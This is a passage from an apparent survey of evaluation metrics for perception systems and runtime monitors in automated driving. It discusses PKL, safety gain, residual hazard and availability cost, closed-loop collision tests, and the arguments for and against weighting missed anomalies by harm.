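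*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that such weights change rankings. It computed PKL for every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation between PKL and mean average precision was 0.93 across all entries, but 0.47 among those with a mean average precision above 0.45. Some of that drop is expected, because a narrower range of quality lowers any correlation. Still, the two metrics could lead a developer to choose different object detectors from among the best. For instance, in the frames with 101 to 110 objects, of which there were only 42, an entry called Noah had a higher mean average precision than another entry, MEGVII (0.71 against 0.58), but a worse PKL (2.38 against 1.98).

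PKL also depends on things other than perception. At night, MEGVII's mean average precision fell from 0.53 to 0.37, yet its PKL improved from 0.77 to 0.30. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning may be easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. An object detector tested mainly at night could therefore get a good PKL while missing more of the objects present. Guo and colleagues also report the median over frames to limit the influence of outliers. This is a poor choice for a safety metric, because a frame in which a missed object completely changes the plan is an outlier.

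Other researchers object to PKL's use of a planner. *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) points out that PKL requires a trained planner and that the size of a PKL value is hard to interpret. Its own metric needs no planner and counts an object as detected if the error in its estimated distance is below a threshold. According to *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022), KL-divergence also assumes real randomness in the planner or the data. With a planner that always picks a single path, the divergence is either zero or infinite.

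Schreier and colleagues found that plain average precision predicted collisions better than changes in the planned path did. They used only one planner and measured these changes as distances between waypoints, not as PKL. Still, the result shows that a metric designed around driving can predict driving performance less well than a simpler one.

None of these experiments applied PKL to unknown objects, though its planner would accept them. The planner's input marks which areas objects occupy but not what the objects are, so a researcher could enter the mattress as one more box. For the same reason, PKL gives a plastic bag and a concrete block of equal size the same weight.

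### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

The metrics so far weight what perception misses or gets wrong. Guerin and colleagues evaluate the effect of a monitor on the whole system. They assign two numbers to what follows each prediction, a safety return $R^S$ and a mission return $R^M$, which is the progress the system makes with its task. With $f$ for the perception model alone, $(f,m)$ for the model with its monitor and $f^*$ for a perfect model, three measures follow:

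$$\text{SG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i) - R^S_f(x_i)\right]$$

$$\text{RH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[R^S_{f^*}(x_i) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right]$$

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left[R^M_f(x_i) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x_i)\right]$$

Safety gain (SG) is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard (RH) is the hazard that remains, and availability cost (AC) is the progress lost to the monitor. SG and RH add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model.

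Suppose X and Y run on 1,000 frames, 100 of which contain one of the anomalies above. Missing a serious anomaly reduces safety return by 1 unit, and missing a minor one reduces it by 0.1. Flagging an anomaly removes its hazard entirely, and each false alarm reduces mission return by 1 unit. X raises 9 false alarms and Y raises 27.

| OOD detector | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
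| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | (8.8 + 5)/1,000 = 0.0138 | (0.2 + 5)/1,000 = 0.0052 | 0.009 |
| Y | (7.8 + 10)/1,000 = 0.0178 | 1.2/1,000 = 0.0012 | 0.027 |

Y removes more hazard but interrupts the drive three times as often. Choosing Y makes sense if a serious miss is worse than 4.5 needless interruptions. This threshold depends on the share of anomalies in the test. If only one frame in 10,000 contained an anomaly and all the rates stayed the same, a serious miss would have to be worse than about 5,000 needless interruptions to justify choosing Y.

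The result also depends on how a researcher defines the returns. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that must brake for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. A monitor stopped the car if image contrast was too low or detections were inconsistent from frame to frame. They ran the scene 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke and sun flare, and evaluated the monitor in two ways.

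| What counts as a hazard | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| collisions | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard as measured by detection errors, with little downside. It prevented four of the eight collisions, but lost 80% of the driving time. Part of that loss comes from the set-up, because any alarm ended the run and all later frames counted as lost. A car that could keep driving after a false alarm would lose less time.

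False alarms can also reduce safety. In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It caught 80% of the unsafe sites but reduced the hazard at the drone's final landing spots by only about a third. When the monitor rejects every site, including safe ones, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. Needless hard braking on a motorway carries a similar risk because traffic behind could hit the car.

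*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the three measures to compare two monitors for an object detector that finds runways in aerial images. One monitor looks for OOD inputs by flagging images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or edges. The other looks for errors by comparing the object detector's internal values with those from correct detections.

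| Test images | Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| ordinary | errors | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| heavy artificial fog | OOD | 0.281 | 0.012 | 0.666 |
| heavy artificial fog | errors | 0.080 | 0.213 | 0.090 |

On ordinary images, the two monitors removed the same amount of hazard, but the OOD monitor rejected more than twice as many good results. In heavy fog it removed nearly all the hazard, mainly because it rejected 95% of the images. A single detection rate would not have shown this. The three measures are weighted by harm only if the returns are, but Dario and colleagues give every wrong image the same weight, so a slightly misplaced runway counts as much as one the object detector missed altogether.

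*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same measures to a monitor for a car's perception component.

### Closed-loop tests

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's decisions affect what it sees next, so researchers can count collisions instead of estimating harm from single frames. Two recent papers use such tests to evaluate perception or monitoring.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) presents a method for deciding where to direct an object detector. The method adds hypothetical objects to a planner's input to find where an overlooked object would change the driving decision. The test covered 155 CARLA routes with three traffic variations each, or 465 drives. It counted a collision as preventable only if the need to brake arose early enough, and excluded side and rear impacts. The method had two preventable collisions, compared with six when the detector processed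 the full-resolution image and five to eight with the other three alternatives.

These numbers are too small to establish an advantage. If two systems were equally safe, eight collisions would split at least as unevenly as two to six about 29% of the time. The paper says the experiment describes braking behaviour, not driving safety. It also reports missed braking and needless hard braking, which can be counted even when no crash occurs.

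*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests monitors that predict whether the planned path will lead to a collision. On recordings from NeuroNCAP, a simulator for dangerous traffic, one version of the paper's monitor had an AUROC of 87.2%. Monte Carlo dropout, also a baseline in the STU lidar tests, had an AUROC of 50.4%, about chance. The recordings come from only 14 scenes, so the 28,025 samples are far from independent.

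NeuroNCAP also has its own score, which weights collisions by severity. As *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) explains, a drive without a collision gets 5 points, and any other gets

$$4 \cdot \max(0,\, 1 - v_i/v_r)$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ a reference speed. With a reference of 25 metres per second, hitting the mattress at 5 metres per second would score 3.2, and hitting it at 12 would score 2.1. *VaViM and VaVAM* criticises the score for ignoring whether the vehicle follows its intended route. An availability cost alongside it would fill part of that gap.

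None of these experiments ranks OOD detectors on unknown objects by both AUROC and a harm-weighted score. The claim that weighting by harm would change the choice of OOD detector therefore rests on examples like X and Y and on evidence from object detectors for known classes. Researchers could test the claim directly by making a simulated car brake whenever the OOD detector raises a flag, with every detector set to the same false alarm rate. They could then compare the detectors' ranking by collisions with their ranking by AUROC.

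### Objections to weighting

Weights are open to dispute. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a NeuroNCAP score based on energy would give the two mattress collisions 3.8 and 3.1 points instead of 3.2 and 2.1. But using an unweighted score is also a choice, because it treats all misses as equally bad. Developers often don't need an exact weight. To choose between X and Y, they only need to agree that a serious miss is more than twice as bad as a minor one. Researchers can publish the ratio at which the choice changes, and they should fix the classes of harm before the test so that nobody can pick the ones that favour their own method.

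Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. With $w = 10$, the ten serious anomalies carry more than half the total weight, and the 100 anomalies together give about as precise a result as 33 equally weighted ones. Y's perfect result on the ten serious anomalies shows only that its miss rate on such anomalies is below 26%, at 95% confidence. Its lead over X on them could also be luck. If two equally good OOD detectors disagreed on five anomalies, all five would favor the same detector about 6% of the time. The remedy is to collect or stage a larger number of serious anomalies. Dropping the weights would make the score look more precise, but only because minor anomalies would dominate it.

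A weighted result applies to one vehicle in one operating domain. The same brick needs a different hazard weight for a heavier vehicle, and a list of anomalies written for motorways may contain none that are serious for a delivery robot at walking pace. Guerin and colleagues state that their measures are valid only for a particular model and domain, and they consider a general evaluation unrealistic for safety-critical uses. This does not weaken a safety case, because safety claims are always conditional on a defined operating domain, as Hodge and colleagues note.

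Scores with different weights are not comparable, which is a drawback for research. Reporting both kinds of score solves most of this problem. Researchers can use AUROC to compare methods across papers, and a developer can apply other weights to the detection rates for each class of harm, if these are reported at one fixed threshold together with the false alarm rate. Any weighted comparison of X and Y can be computed from the four numbers 88, 5, 78 and 10. Philion and colleagues likewise do not want PKL to be the only metric. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest weighting misses and false alarms by severity. Unweighted scores are still useful for a quick comparison, since plain average precision correlated at 0.90 with collisions. In that experiment, computing the metrics took about four minutes, whereas driving all the routes with one model took three days.

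In a test, an unknown object is unknown to the model but not to the people who label it. They can see, for example, that it is a mattress, how far away it is and whether it lies in the lane. This weakens the hardest objection to weighting by hazard, which is that nobody can weight the harm of an unknown object. In service, position and speed still give some information, and the hypothetical objects in *Check Your Blind Spots* show how a planner could identify the places where any solid object would matter. But neither position nor a planner can show what the object is made of. A developer could treat every unknown object in the vehicle's path as serious, which would be right for a concrete block but would also make the car brake for an empty cardboard box.
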